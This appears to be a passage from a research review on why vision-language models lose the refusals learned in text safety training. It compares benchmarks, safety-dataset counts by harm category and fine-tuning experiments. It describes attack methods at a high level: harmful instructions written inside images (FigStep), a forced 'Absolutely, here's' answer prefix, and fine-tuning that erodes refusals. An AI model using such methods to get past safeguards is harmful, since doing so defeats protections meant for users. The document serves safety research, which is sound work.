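| Privacy | 1st to 4th of 5 | 5th of 8 | 4th of 7 | 4th of 4 | 2nd of 6 |
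| Sexual content | – | 6th of 8 (pornography) | 2nd of 7 (pornography) | – | 5th of 6 |

The MM-SafetyBench columns leave out political and professional topics, which have different scoring rules. A dash means the test has no separate result for that harm. *MSTS* is missing because its results are pooled.

The STOU column comes from a sample of 290 requests, which the researchers repeated in five voices to see whether the speaker's apparent age or sex mattered. The ranks use the average over those voices. The share of unsafe answers ranged only from 63% for financial harm to 79% for societal harm, and each type had only 34 to 63 requests, so chance could easily change the order.

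### Why the ranks clash

Privacy ranks last in *CSR-Bench* and second in STOU because the two benchmarks test different behavior. Many privacy requests in *CSR-Bench* involve sensitive information visible in the image. For example, one user shows a signature and asks whether it is readable, and a safe model warns the user or avoids repeating the details. In STOU, users ask for help spying on people, such as by filming a woman without her noticing.

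Hate shows a similar split. Both models in the MM-SafetyBench columns did relatively well on hate speech. The requests in *CSR-Bench* ask who looks more honest or who should get a mortgage. They contain no insults, so a model that has learned to refuse hateful language may still answer them. STOU's societal category includes hate speech and discrimination, but also much milder matters, such as a driver asking whether it is fine to skip the checkout log for a company car. The category's high rate of unsafe answers is therefore weak evidence about hate.

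Only the 2024 experiment ranks self-harm separately, and it came last there. STOU groups self-injury with attacks on other people as physical harm. Its finding that models protect the user poorly need not contradict the 2024 result, because requests that endanger the user cover all six types of harm, including sending cash to a stranger who makes threats and writing a humiliating caption for one's own video. A model could refuse nearly every request about suicide and still do badly on this group.

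Differences in content can't explain every disagreement between rankings. On MM-SafetyBench, illegal activity ranks first for LLaVA-1.5-7B and last for Qwen2.5-VL. The models themselves probably differ in which harms they refuse, since the tests' different scoring scales and slightly different images are unlikely to account for such a large change. Qwen2.5-VL's low rank also fits Ford and colleagues' finding that flat refusals were most likely when the request involved illegal activity.

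## How much text safety training did each kind of harm receive?

Public safety datasets contain far more material on violence and hate than on self-harm. BeaverTails, which provides the most detailed counts, has about 39 times as many labels for violence as for self-harm. Even these counts are a rough guide to how well a model has learned to refuse. Much less is known about the safety training of the backbones whose refusal losses researchers have measured. Meta described Llama-2-Chat's safety training in detail but didn't give totals for each kind of harm, and Vicuna learned to refuse by copying another model.

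### What developers disclosed about the backbones

Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, had no dedicated safety training. According to *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), its developers fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. Vicuna learned some of ChatGPT's refusals from these conversations. The amount of refusal training it received on fraud, for example, depended on how often users shared conversations in which ChatGPT refused to help with fraud.

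Vicuna copied ChatGPT's refusals fairly well overall. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) tested four language models on 140 harmful prompts and found Vicuna-7B about as safe as gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The test had only ten prompts in each of 14 categories, too few to show which kinds of refusal Vicuna had copied badly.

The preference training for Llama-2-Chat used about 100,000 safety examples and 900,000 helpfulness examples. Annotators labeled the safety prompts by risk category, so Meta could have counted the prompts in each category, but *Llama 2* does not report those counts. The labels seem to have been more specific than the three broad groups in the annotators' instructions, since one example in the paper is labeled "False Information / Disinformation".

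Meta tested the effect of the total amount of safety data by training six versions of the model with between 0% and 100% of the safety examples. The average safety score rose as the share grew. But Meta didn't vary the amount for each harm separately, so the experiment can't show whether harms with fewer examples end up with weaker refusals.

There is less information about Qwen-Chat and InternLM2-Chat. Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose these models partly because their developers had built in safety measures, but we can't tell from this which harms the measures addressed.

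In the paper on GPT-5's safe completions, Yuan and colleagues sort about 9,000 safety-related prompts into four categories: 67.13% concern illicit activity, 13.65% hate, 9.81% sensitive information and 9.41% erotic content. Self-harm isn't one of the categories. OpenAI sampled these prompts from ChatGPT use to test its models. The paper gives no similar breakdown of the training data, so the percentages don't show how much safety training each kind of harm received.

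### What the public datasets contain

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential Anthropic collection of 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get a chatbot to say something harmful. Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attempts with up to two of 20 topics each. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse, human trafficking, terrorism and animal abuse were among the less common tags.

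This order partly reflects how the crowdworkers chose topics and wrote their attempts. They picked their own topics and were encouraged to stay within what they could tolerate. About 50 of them produced 80% of the attempts. Some saved time by using a template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter and aimed at a given group. A worker could produce dozens of hate speech examples this way without adding much variety. The skew also carried over into safety training, because Anthropic used 17,739 of these conversations to train the model that scored answers for harmlessness.

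To build BeaverTails, Ji, Liu and colleagues took opening questions mostly from the same Anthropic collection, had a language model called Alpaca-7B answer them, and paid more than 70 crowdworkers to label the questions and answers as pairs. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the counts for the larger of the dataset's two versions. The table shows the counts for its training portion, and the last column gives each category's share of all 280,505 harm labels.

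| BeaverTails category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 79,544 | 28.4% |
| Nonviolent unethical behavior | 59,992 | 21.4% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 28,769 | 10.3% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 27,127 | 9.7% |
| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | 24,006 | 8.6% |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 16,724 | 6.0% |
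| Privacy violation | 14,774 | 5.3% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 9,233 | 3.3% |
| Sexually explicit content | 6,876 | 2.5% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | 3,835 | 1.4% |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | 1.2% |
| Terrorism, organized crime | 2,457 | 0.9% |
| Self-harm | 2,024 | 0.7% |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 0.6% |

Five of these categories correspond to the ones in the 2024 experiment that added matching pictures to harmful requests. Violence has the most labels of the five, followed by financial crime, privacy violation, animal abuse and self-harm.

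A later dataset from the same group may cover the categories of harm more evenly. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs in 19 categories. Language models wrote most of the prompts, one category at a time, working from 30 examples for each, so the mix depends less on crowdworkers' preferences. Self-harm has no category of its own and would have to fall under physical or psychological harm.

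In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the 92,000 examples in WildGuardMix to train and test a moderation tool that flags harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. The dataset is therefore weak evidence of what a chat model learned to refuse, unless a developer also trained the model on it. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) lists the dataset's 13 categories, none of which is specifically for self-harm. The closest is probably "Mental Health & Over-Reliance Crisis".

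These datasets share sources, so they aren't independent evidence of what safety training usually covers. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix both draw on Anthropic's collection, and *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes a method for training safer chat models, took most of its prompts from Anthropic's collection and BeaverTails. If Anthropic's crowdworkers avoided writing about self-harm because they found it upsetting, the resulting shortage of self-harm prompts could have carried over to all the other datasets.

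Test sets have a similar gap. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the requests from ten earlier safety benchmarks into 44 topics. Self-harm appeared about a third as often as fraud, sexual content or social stereotypes. Personal information and crimes against animals were also rare. These counts come from test sets, not training data, but they suggest that safety researchers in general have written relatively few requests about self-harm.

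### Why counts are a poor measure of coverage

The BeaverTails counts measure harmful answers, not refusals. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, the dataset can label a question-answer pair safe even when the question is harmful, if the answer is a refusal. The pair is then counted among the 134,185 safe pairs in the training split instead of in a harm category. If Alpaca-7B refused most questions about self-harm, that category would look small even if the dataset contained many such questions.

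A large number of harmful answers in the training data means more safety training only under some training methods. In preference training, a harmful answer can serve as the worse of two answers, so the model learns to avoid it. But a model trained to imitate the same answer would learn to be harmful.

Categories also overlap. Across its training and test parts, BeaverTails has 312,266 harm labels on about 185,000 unsafe pairs, or about 1.7 per pair. Hate speech and discrimination often occur together, with a correlation of 0.41. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55. Adding the counts for two related categories would count many examples twice.

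The violence category is especially broad. Ji and colleagues explain that it includes detailed instructions that help someone commit a crime, even one that involves no physical force. An answer explaining how to run a scam could be labeled as violence, financial crime and unethical behavior at once. Some of the 79,544 violence labels may therefore be about fraud, and the 39-to-1 ratio of violence to self-harm probably overstates the gap between self-harm and violence in the ordinary sense.

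Repetition also inflates the counts. The larger version of BeaverTails contains 333,963 labeled question-answer pairs, but only 99,734 are different, because more than three crowdworkers labeled each pair on average. If self-harm was typical, its 2,024 labels cover about 600 different pairs. The dataset also has about six answers per prompt, since the different pairs came from 16,851 prompts, and a model probably learns less from six answers to the same prompt than it would if each answered a different one.

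A high count of training examples can even mean that the model often failed to refuse that kind of harm, and its refusals may still be fragile after the training. Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, look for flaws in Llama-2-Chat, and used what they found for further training. Developers who work this way add the most examples where the model fails most often.

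Examples about one harm can also teach a model to refuse others. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) trained part of a model on safe examples from four categories: drugs and weapons, psychological harm, cybercrime and economic crime. It varied the number of examples per category from 20 to 100. In one version of the model, the score for economic crime rose from 75 to 87. The score for white-collar crime, which was not one of the four, rose from 80 to 92, and the score for mental manipulation rose from 81.8 to 90. But the score for privacy violation rose from 83 to 86 and then fell to 81.

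Both of the untrained categories that improved are similar to a trained category, so the benefit may depend on how similar two harms are. Refusal of self-harm requests might improve with training examples about psychological harm but only slightly with examples about theft. A good measure of coverage would have to partly count examples from related categories, but nobody knows how much weight to give them.

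Newer training methods make example counts even less informative. OpenAI writes a policy for each category of harm and trains its models to reason about that policy before they answer. A model trained this way could handle a category that had few training examples, because the policy states how to respond.

### Matching test categories to training categories

"Physical harm", one of the 11 categories in the test by Qi and colleagues, includes both weapons and self-harm. BeaverTails splits these subjects, with 16,724 labels for drugs, weapons and banned substances and 2,024 for self-harm. The estimate of how much training covered physical harm is therefore about eight times higher if one matches it to the weapons category instead of self-harm. Adding the two gives 18,748 labels, but 89% of them come from the category for drugs and weapons.

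A fairer method would be to sort the test's 30 physical harm requests by subject and weight the counts to match. If 20 of them concerned weapons and 10 concerned self-harm (invented numbers), the weighted average would be

(20 × 16,724 + 10 × 2,024) / 30 = 11,824

Even this average would hide the difference between weapons and self-harm requests. If the model kept refusing the weapons requests but began answering the self-harm ones, physical harm as a whole would show moderate coverage and a moderate loss of refusals. Comparing the two subjects separately would show that the loss was entirely in self-harm, which received little safety training.

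*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that physical harm in CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions, includes assault, self-harm and weapon making. Counting assault would add the violence category, which has 79,544 labels. Economic harm in CatQA means financial fraud, investment scams and similar crimes, while the OpenAI policy behind Qi's economic harm category mentions gambling and multi-level marketing.

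The next table shows the closest matches for six common kinds of harm in three of the datasets.

| Harm | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Financial crime, property crime, theft | Economic crime; white-collar crime; cybercrime | Fraud and assisting illegal activities |
| Violence | Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Violence; physical harm | Violence and physical harm |
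| Hate | Hate speech; discrimination | Insulting behavior; discriminatory behavior | Toxic language and hate speech; stereotypes and discrimination |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | No separate category | No separate category |
| Privacy | Privacy violation | Privacy violation | Private information; sensitive information of organizations |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit content | Sexual content | Sexual content |

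Privacy and sexual content are the easiest to match, at least by name. Fraud is harder to match because PKU-SafeRLHF splits it across three categories, one of which also includes computer viruses. BeaverTails has no separate category for malware, one of the four harms for which Qi and colleagues found the weakest safety after fine-tuning.

### Backbones with public safety data

A direct test of the coverage explanation needs a backbone with public safety examples that can be counted for each harm. Ji, Liu and colleagues trained one such model when they used BeaverTails, a public dataset with category labels, to make Alpaca-7B safer. Most of what that model learned about refusing comes from this dataset. Researchers could turn this model into a vision-language model and measure the refusal loss for each harm. They could also remove most of the examples for one harm from the safety training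 and check whether the refusal loss for that harm increases. None of the studies that compared vision-language models with their backbones used a model like this.

Molmo, a family of vision-language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is another candidate. Some versions use the institute's OLMo language models, whose training data is public. But a Molmo model would be suitable only if its OLMo backbone had gone through safety training before the developers added images, because otherwise there would be little refusal to lose.

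## Do the least-trained harms lose the most refusal?

There is no good evidence that the harms a backbone saw least in its text safety training lose the most refusal. In a rough comparison of five harms, self-harm had the fewest examples in a public dataset of safety examples, but it lost the smallest share of its refusals. This comparison can't settle the question, because none of the backbones was trained on that dataset. Experiments that changed the safety training provide better evidence. In these, models learned to refuse kinds of harm that the new examples left out, and the form of the examples often mattered more than their subject.

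### Where the idea comes from

Qi and colleagues proposed the explanation in 2023, after fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened their models' safety most on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. They suggested that developers may have used different amounts of safety data for different harms, or that the pretraining text, from which a model learns language before any safety training, may be uneven. They also suggested that strengthening the weak categories during safety training would keep models safer through later fine-tuning.

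An experiment could separate the two causes. If uneven safety data is responsible, adding refusals about fraud to the safety training should reduce later refusal loss for fraud. If pretraining text is responsible, the loss could remain even after developers balanced their safety data. For example, pretraining text contains a lot of campaign writing, so a model might start complying again with requests for political persuasion more easily than with requests for hate speech.

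The same four categories were weak in both Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta and OpenAI trained these models separately, so gaps in safety training explain the pattern only if both companies neglected the same harms. They could have, since safety researchers have written little about some subjects. But they probably also pretrained on much of the same public text, which would explain the match just as well.

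Publicly available safety data gives mixed support to the idea that models lose the most refusal on the harms least covered in training. Political topics fit this explanation, making up only 3.3% of the harm labels in BeaverTails. But financial crime has the third most labels of the 14 categories, so low coverage doesn't explain the weakness on fraud.

The hypothesis is that, within one backbone, harm categories with a smaller share of the text safety training should lose more refusal when developers train the model on images. Comparing categories across backbones would confuse the effect of a category's share with the effect of the total amount of safety data.

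### What it predicts for absolute and relative loss

The prediction depends on how one measures the loss. Suppose that more safety examples raise the backbone's refusal rate in a category, and that training on images then divides the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) by the same factor k in every category. If the backbone's odds of refusal are o, then

relative loss = (k − 1) / (k + o)

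absolute loss = o(k − 1) / ((1 + o)(k + o))

As coverage grows, o grows and the relative loss falls steadily. The absolute loss rises until o equals the square root of k, then falls. The next table uses k = 6 and invented starting rates.

| Backbone refuses | Vision-language model refuses | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 16 points | 80% |
| 50% | 14% | 36 points | 71% |
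| 71% | 29% | 42 points | 59% |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33% |
| 99% | 94% | 5 points | 5% |

Under these assumptions, the hypothesis makes a clear prediction only for relative loss. A poorly covered harm can lose few percentage points because the backbone rarely refused it in the first place. Financial crime in LLaVA-1.5 may be an example. It lost the fewest points but ranked third of five in relative loss.

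Coverage might also make refusals more durable, so that k is smaller for well-covered harms. To test this, researchers would need to compare two categories that the backbone refuses equally often but that received different amounts of training. If the better-covered category loses less refusal, the extra examples made its refusals more durable. If both lose the same amount, coverage affects refusal loss only through the starting rate.

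### Forgotten refusals in text-only models

The closest evidence in favor comes from text-only language models. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) asked whether fine-tuning makes a model forget some safety examples more readily than others. They trained a 7B Llama model on 2,000 safe examples from an expanded version of BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks, such as classifying news and the sentiment of film reviews, and solving math problems. Most runs also included some harmful examples.

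During the fine-tuning, they repeatedly gave the model the requests from its safety training and scored each answer 1 if it was harmful and 0 if not. For request i, they counted

forgettings of i = number of checks at which the score of i was higher than before fine-tuning

Any request with a count of at least one went into a "vulnerable" group, and the rest went into an "invulnerable" group.

Despite its name, the count measures how many checks find a harmful answer, not how many separate times the model forgets. A request that gets a harmful answer at all five checks scores five, even if the model forgot only once. If the model never learned to refuse a request and already answered it harmfully before fine-tuning, the score can't rise, and the request is classed as invulnerable. Very poor training coverage could therefore make a request look robust.

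The model stopped refusing many of the same requests whichever task it was fine-tuned on. It stopped refusing about twice as many when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful as when all of it was harmless, but the two groups of requests overlapped heavily. The harmless setting is the closest to visual instruction tuning. Refusals of the vulnerable requests were also more sensitive to small changes in the model's weights, as one would expect if the model had learned those refusals poorly.

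Chen and colleagues say that the vulnerable examples are often underrepresented in the safety data, which would link forgetting to coverage. But they give no counts by subject and say only that the vulnerable group is smaller than the invulnerable one. If a model forgot 15% of the requests in every harm category, the forgotten group would be small, yet no harm would be underrepresented in it. Because the groups are defined by forgetting, their sizes can't show which harms a model forgets. BeaverTails labels its examples by harm, so researchers could count the forgotten requests in each category.

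One of their comparisons also casts doubt on rarity as the cause. With ordinary safety training, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 32.9% of the time. Their defense cut this to 20.0% by sampling more from whichever group the model was currently handling worse, and by making the refusals less sensitive to changes in the weights. When they instead sampled each group in inverse proportion to its size, the rate was 28.6%, and a version of the defense that ignored groups reached 26.4%. Correcting for the vulnerable group's small size therefore did no better than ignoring the groups, while sampling more from the group the model was handling worse did help.

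The groups found on Llama also helped protect a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. When trained with the defense and those groups, it gave harmful answers 22% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 33% after ordinary safety training. Some requests may be harder to keep refusing in any model. But both models learned from the same safety data, so a shared gap in coverage could produce the same result.

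### When the backbone refuses everything

Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost every text request in all five categories that Li and colleagues tested. When the requests came with matching pictures, the refusal rate of MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fell by 27 points on self-harm and 61 on financial crime. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on text did not predict which category would lose more.

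This counts against text refusal as a predictor, but not directly against coverage. A model can score 100% in two categories and still refuse less firmly in one of them. If training on images and adding a picture multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor in every category, Llama 2's original odds would have to be about four times as high for financial crime as for self-harm. For example, its rates of harmful answers could have been 0.4% and 0.1%. With 150 requests per category, the expected numbers of harmful answers would then be 0.6 and 0.15, so finding none in either category would be unsurprising.

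However, with those starting rates, the odds of a harmful answer would have to rise almost 400-fold, whereas a factor of about 6 was enough to reproduce most of the pattern in LLaVA-1.5. The need for such a large increase makes this account less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

There is some evidence that extra safety examples can strengthen refusals after scores on plain requests stop improving. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 to 2,000 images from their VLGuard safety dataset. A small number was enough to make the model refuse plain harmful requests, while larger numbers made it better at resisting an added instruction to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". They varied the total amount of data rather than the amount for each harm, but the same could be true within a category.

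The two MiniGPT models share this backbone, so coverage can't explain why the order of the middle three harms differs between them. It could still help explain why financial crime lost the most refusal and self-harm the least in both.

### Ranking five harms by coverage and by loss

BeaverTails has separate counts for these five categories, which allows a rough direct test. From most labels to fewest, they are violence, financial crime, privacy violation, animal abuse and self-harm. If coverage protects refusals, relative loss should increase in that order, with self-harm losing the most.

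Spearman's rank correlation compares two such orders. If d is the difference between a category's two ranks and n is the number of categories,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the orders match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. In MiniGPT-v2, violence has the most labels but the third largest loss, so its d is 2. Financial crime and privacy violation each differ by one rank, and the other two categories have the same rank in both orders. The squared differences add up to 6, which gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The table shows the results of the same test for each model's losses with matching pictures.

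| Model | Labels and absolute loss | Labels and relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all weights trained | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4V | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Every value is positive, so the harms with more labels tended to lose more refusal. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for relative loss. BeaverTails defines violence broadly, which inflates its count, but that doesn't explain the result. The other four categories rank in exactly the same order by number of labels and by loss in MiniGPT-v2, Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V.

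None of these correlations is statistically significant. Five categories have 120 possible orders, and ten of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.9 or at most −0.9, so chance would produce a result that extreme 8.3% of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass the usual two-sided 5% threshold. In an experiment with all 14 BeaverTails categories, a correlation of about 0.54 would be enough. The six models are also not independent tests.

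The larger problem is that BeaverTails didn't train these backbones. The test works only if their safety data had a similar mix to BeaverTails.

Li and colleagues detected harmful answers with a judge model trained on BeaverTails, which has few self-harm examples. The judge might therefore have missed harmful answers about self-harm, making the refusal loss in that category look too small. Their comparison with human raters makes a large bias of this kind unlikely.

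Developers often add the most safety examples where a model fails, so even a reliable positive correlation between a category's number of safety examples and its refusal loss wouldn't mean that the examples weaken refusals. Only experiments that vary how many examples each category gets can separate these two explanations.

### Changing the safety data

More safety data helps overall, but the benefit can level off quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca's everyday instructions, the share of answers with the highest harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing in 250 safety examples reduced the final rate to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

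VLGuard's training set covers some harms much more than others. It has 204 unsafe images about violence and 199 about sexual content, but only 55 about disinformation and 29 in a mixed group for discrimination not based on sex or race. Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 72.6% of the unsafe test images. Afterward, it failed to refuse 0.23%, or one image in 442. Refusal after training could therefore hardly have differed between categories, even though violence had seven times as many training images as the mixed discrimination group.

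This result shows that a few examples can be enough to teach a refusal, but not that the refusal will last. Zong and colleagues measured refusal right after the safety training, whereas the hypothesis is about what remains after later training on something else. The smallest group also had only 14 test images.

They also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B twice, each time on 500 images from VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. One set of 500 was random, and the other excluded everything related to privacy. Even without privacy examples, the attack success rate on unsafe privacy images fell to zero. The test set has 69 such images, so the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

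The model had to extend its refusals to privacy, which was missing from the new data but may not have been new to the model. Vicuna had probably learned some refusals about privacy from ChatGPT's conversations. Training on images might have suppressed them, and new refusals about other harms might have restored them. A full test of the hypothesis would require removing privacy from the backbone's text safety training and then training the model on ordinary images.

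General caution could also account for some of the result. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to about 81%. The privacy experiment included the same number of ordinary examples, so its model was probably less cautious than the one trained on VLGuard alone, but still more cautious than the original.

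*Dialectics of Alignment* likewise found that safety training on some harms can also make a model safer on similar harms that the examples didn't cover. Examples of similar harms could therefore protect a model well against a harm that has few examples of its own.

Developers can also prevent the loss by adding safety examples to the training on images. Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard into LLaVA's visual instruction tuning, where it made up 0.3% of the data. On XSTest's unsafe questions, which contain no images, the resulting 7B model had an attack success rate of 4%, below even Vicuna's 9.5%. This fits the idea that models lose refusals partly because the image training contains so few refusals, regardless of gaps in their earlier safety training.

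How well refusals last depends on the kind of responses in the training examples as well as the number of examples. In the text-only experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models that had learned varied explanations stayed safer than those that had learned a stock refusal, although both had the same coverage of every harm.

### Text examples and image examples

The hypothesis concerns text safety training, but text examples don't reliably teach a model to refuse harmful images. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety dataset and compared the result with fine-tuning on VLGuard. The text data cut the attack success rate on AdvBench's written instructions from 6.5% to zero. On FigStep, a benchmark that writes harmful instructions inside images, the rate fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. Fine-tuning on VLGuard reduced both rates to zero.

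A later comparison found that text examples worked much better. *VLSBench* describes training with 1,000 harmless examples and 2,000 harmful text requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, each paired with a safe answer written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of safe answers before safety training, after this text training and after training on VLGuard. In the MM-SafetyBench row, the key phrase is written in the image.

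| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | Text | VLGuard | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | Text | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 50.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 | 87.2 | 98.8 | 100 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 19.7 | 62.4 | 95.2 | 27.8 | 74.4 | 96.0 |
| *VLSBench* | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

The two studies report very different results on FigStep, even though both tested LLaVA-1.5-7B. One possible reason is that the later study attached an all-black image to every text example during training. The model may have learned to refuse when an image was present, which it wouldn't learn from text alone. The studies also used different safety data and judges, and neither tested which of these differences mattered.

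Text examples helped least when the written question gave no hint of the harm. *VLSBench* consists of such cases. In one, the user asks for the best amount of something to take for fast results, and only the image shows that the request concerns drugs. In many older benchmarks, including FigStep, the text reveals enough for a model to refuse without understanding the image.

PKU-SafeRLHF's wider range of subjects didn't make up for its lack of images. It has 19 harm categories to VLGuard's four main ones, but VLGuard protected better in all six comparisons in the table, though only slightly on FigStep. Counting a backbone's text examples on each subject may therefore miss the coverage that matters most for requests whose harm lies in the image.

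These scores measure safe answers, which include warnings as well as refusals. After text training, Qwen2-VL refused 11.7% of the *VLSBench* requests and gave a warning for another 55.7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from warnings rather than refusals.

The benchmark could also help test whether harms with less training coverage lose more refusal. It has 370 requests about self-harm, for which VLGuard has no category. The paper charts results by category for selected models but doesn't compare them with the number of training examples for each harm.

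### Refusing to point

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly that the form of the examples matters. The paper is about grounding, in which a model answers by marking a point or drawing a box on an image. A robot or a program can then act on that location. The researchers posed each harmful question twice, asking once for an answer in words and once for a location.

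Models refused far less often when the answer was a location. On the study's direct-harm requests, which come from the VLSU benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% when asked to answer in words and 9.7% when asked for a bounding box. The subject and the image were the same both times, so training coverage of the subject can't explain the gap.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a mix that included 120 refusals, 70 about direct harms and 50 about stereotypes. It then refused 96.5% of the direct-harm requests for a location. For stereotypes, such as being asked to mark which person in a photograph uses drugs, the refusal rate rose from 15.0% to 92.8%. Refusal was high in all 15 categories of direct harm and all nine categories of bias, even though the direct-harm examples averaged fewer than five per category.

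Shayegani and colleagues also left robot safety out of the training entirely, then tested it with harmful requests they had made from a set of robot-safety rules called Asimov-2.0. The rate of refusing to mark a location for these requests still rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. It reached 97% for requests that would harm a person, but only 64% for those that would damage property and 59% for those that would damage the robot.

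That uneven result could reflect what the training examples covered, because all the stereotype examples, and perhaps many of the others, concerned people. But damaging a robot is less serious than injuring someone, so a model might refuse requests to damage one less often even if its training covered both harms equally.

To separate the effect of a request's form from that of its subject, the researchers repeated the training with only some of the refusals. When they kept just the 20 refusals of requests for answers in words, the model's refusal of direct-harm requests of that kind rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, but its refusal to mark locations fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. When they kept just the 100 refusals of requests for a location, refusal rose to 94.2% for locations and 95.6% for answers in words. The second set was larger, which may explain part of its advantage, but the difference in size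 can't easily explain why the 20 examples improved one kind of refusal and not the other.

The fine-tuning also made the model somewhat more cautious in general. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, it refused 24.7% after training on the full mix, up from 15.3%. When it was trained without the mix's harmless safety-related examples, it refused nearly every harmful request for a location, but also every harmless request in the bias test. A model that refuses this broadly would look safe in every category, including those with no safety examples.

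## What else could explain the differences between harms?

The best-supported rival explanation is that images fail to trigger refusal, whatever the request is about. This would account for much of the drop in refusals when a model sees an image, but it explains differences between harms only to the extent that the backbone already refused some harms more often than others. Other explanations cover smaller parts of the pattern: some harms are hard to show in a picture, the image training data contained harmful examples, and benchmarks don't score every harm in the same way.

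### Images that don't trigger refusal

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the hidden states, which are the numbers that represent each word or piece of an image. Xu and colleagues looked for the layer where refusal begins. They took harmful texts that the models had refused and converted the hidden states at each layer into a prediction of the next word. For every possible word, they compared its probability P at layer j with its probability one layer earlier:

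change at layer j = log(P at layer j / P at layer j − 1)

The researchers defined the start of refusal as the first layer where "sorry" or a similar word showed the largest change of any word. The models also gave the most weight to the harmful words around these layers. When the researchers hid those words from the model in blocks of five layers, refusals fell most if the block covered those layers. They had instructed the models to answer "Sorry but I cannot" to harmful input, so the method may partly locate where a model follows that instruction.

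At these layers, an image's hidden states differed from those of its caption far more than their similarity in meaning would suggest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the layers that detect harm in words can't detect it in the picture. When they added the caption's average hidden state to the image's, refusals rose, especially when they did this at these layers. The model could evidently still refuse, given the right signal. But the added numbers also carried the caption's content, so this was close to giving the model the harmful words.

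They then added a repair to the training on images. Ordinary visual instruction tuning trains a model only on its answers. Their method also trains it, at every layer, to give an image hidden states close to those of its caption. They applied it to Mistral-7B-Instruct with LLaVA's usual data and no safety examples containing images. The table compares the repaired model's refusals of images with the backbone's refusals of captions.

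| Content | Backbone, caption | Repaired model, image | Relative loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.5% | 30.8% | 41% |
| Knives | 45.9% | 29.4% | 36% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2% | 22.7% | 47% |
| Alcohol | 32.5% | 17.9% | 45% |
| Pornography | 27.5% | 20.7% | 25% |
| Cigarettes | 22.6% | 17.3% | 23% |
| Blood | 12.3% | 9.5% | 23% |

LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone, refused at most 2% of the images in any category. The repaired model's ranking is almost the same as the backbone's, with only alcohol and pornography switching places. The differences between kinds of content seem to have already been in the backbone, but were hidden because the unrepaired model refused almost no images. Xu and colleagues got similar results when they tested the defense from *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, which converts images into text, with rates from 7.5% for blood to 28.6% for knives.

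The remaining losses don't fit the training-coverage explanation well. If the backbone refused gun and knife content more often because its safety training covered them better, those refusals should have declined least. Instead, refusals fell by 36% to 47% for the four kinds of content it refused most, and by 23% to 25% for the other three. The comparison is indirect because nobody outside the company that made Mistral knows what the model's safety training covered.

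The repair relies on text as well as images. During training, the model received each image with a related text from a collection that included 5,000 harmful texts, and supplying related texts during use raised refusal further. A higher score also isn't always an improvement. In one published example, the repaired model declined to describe a young man drinking beer.

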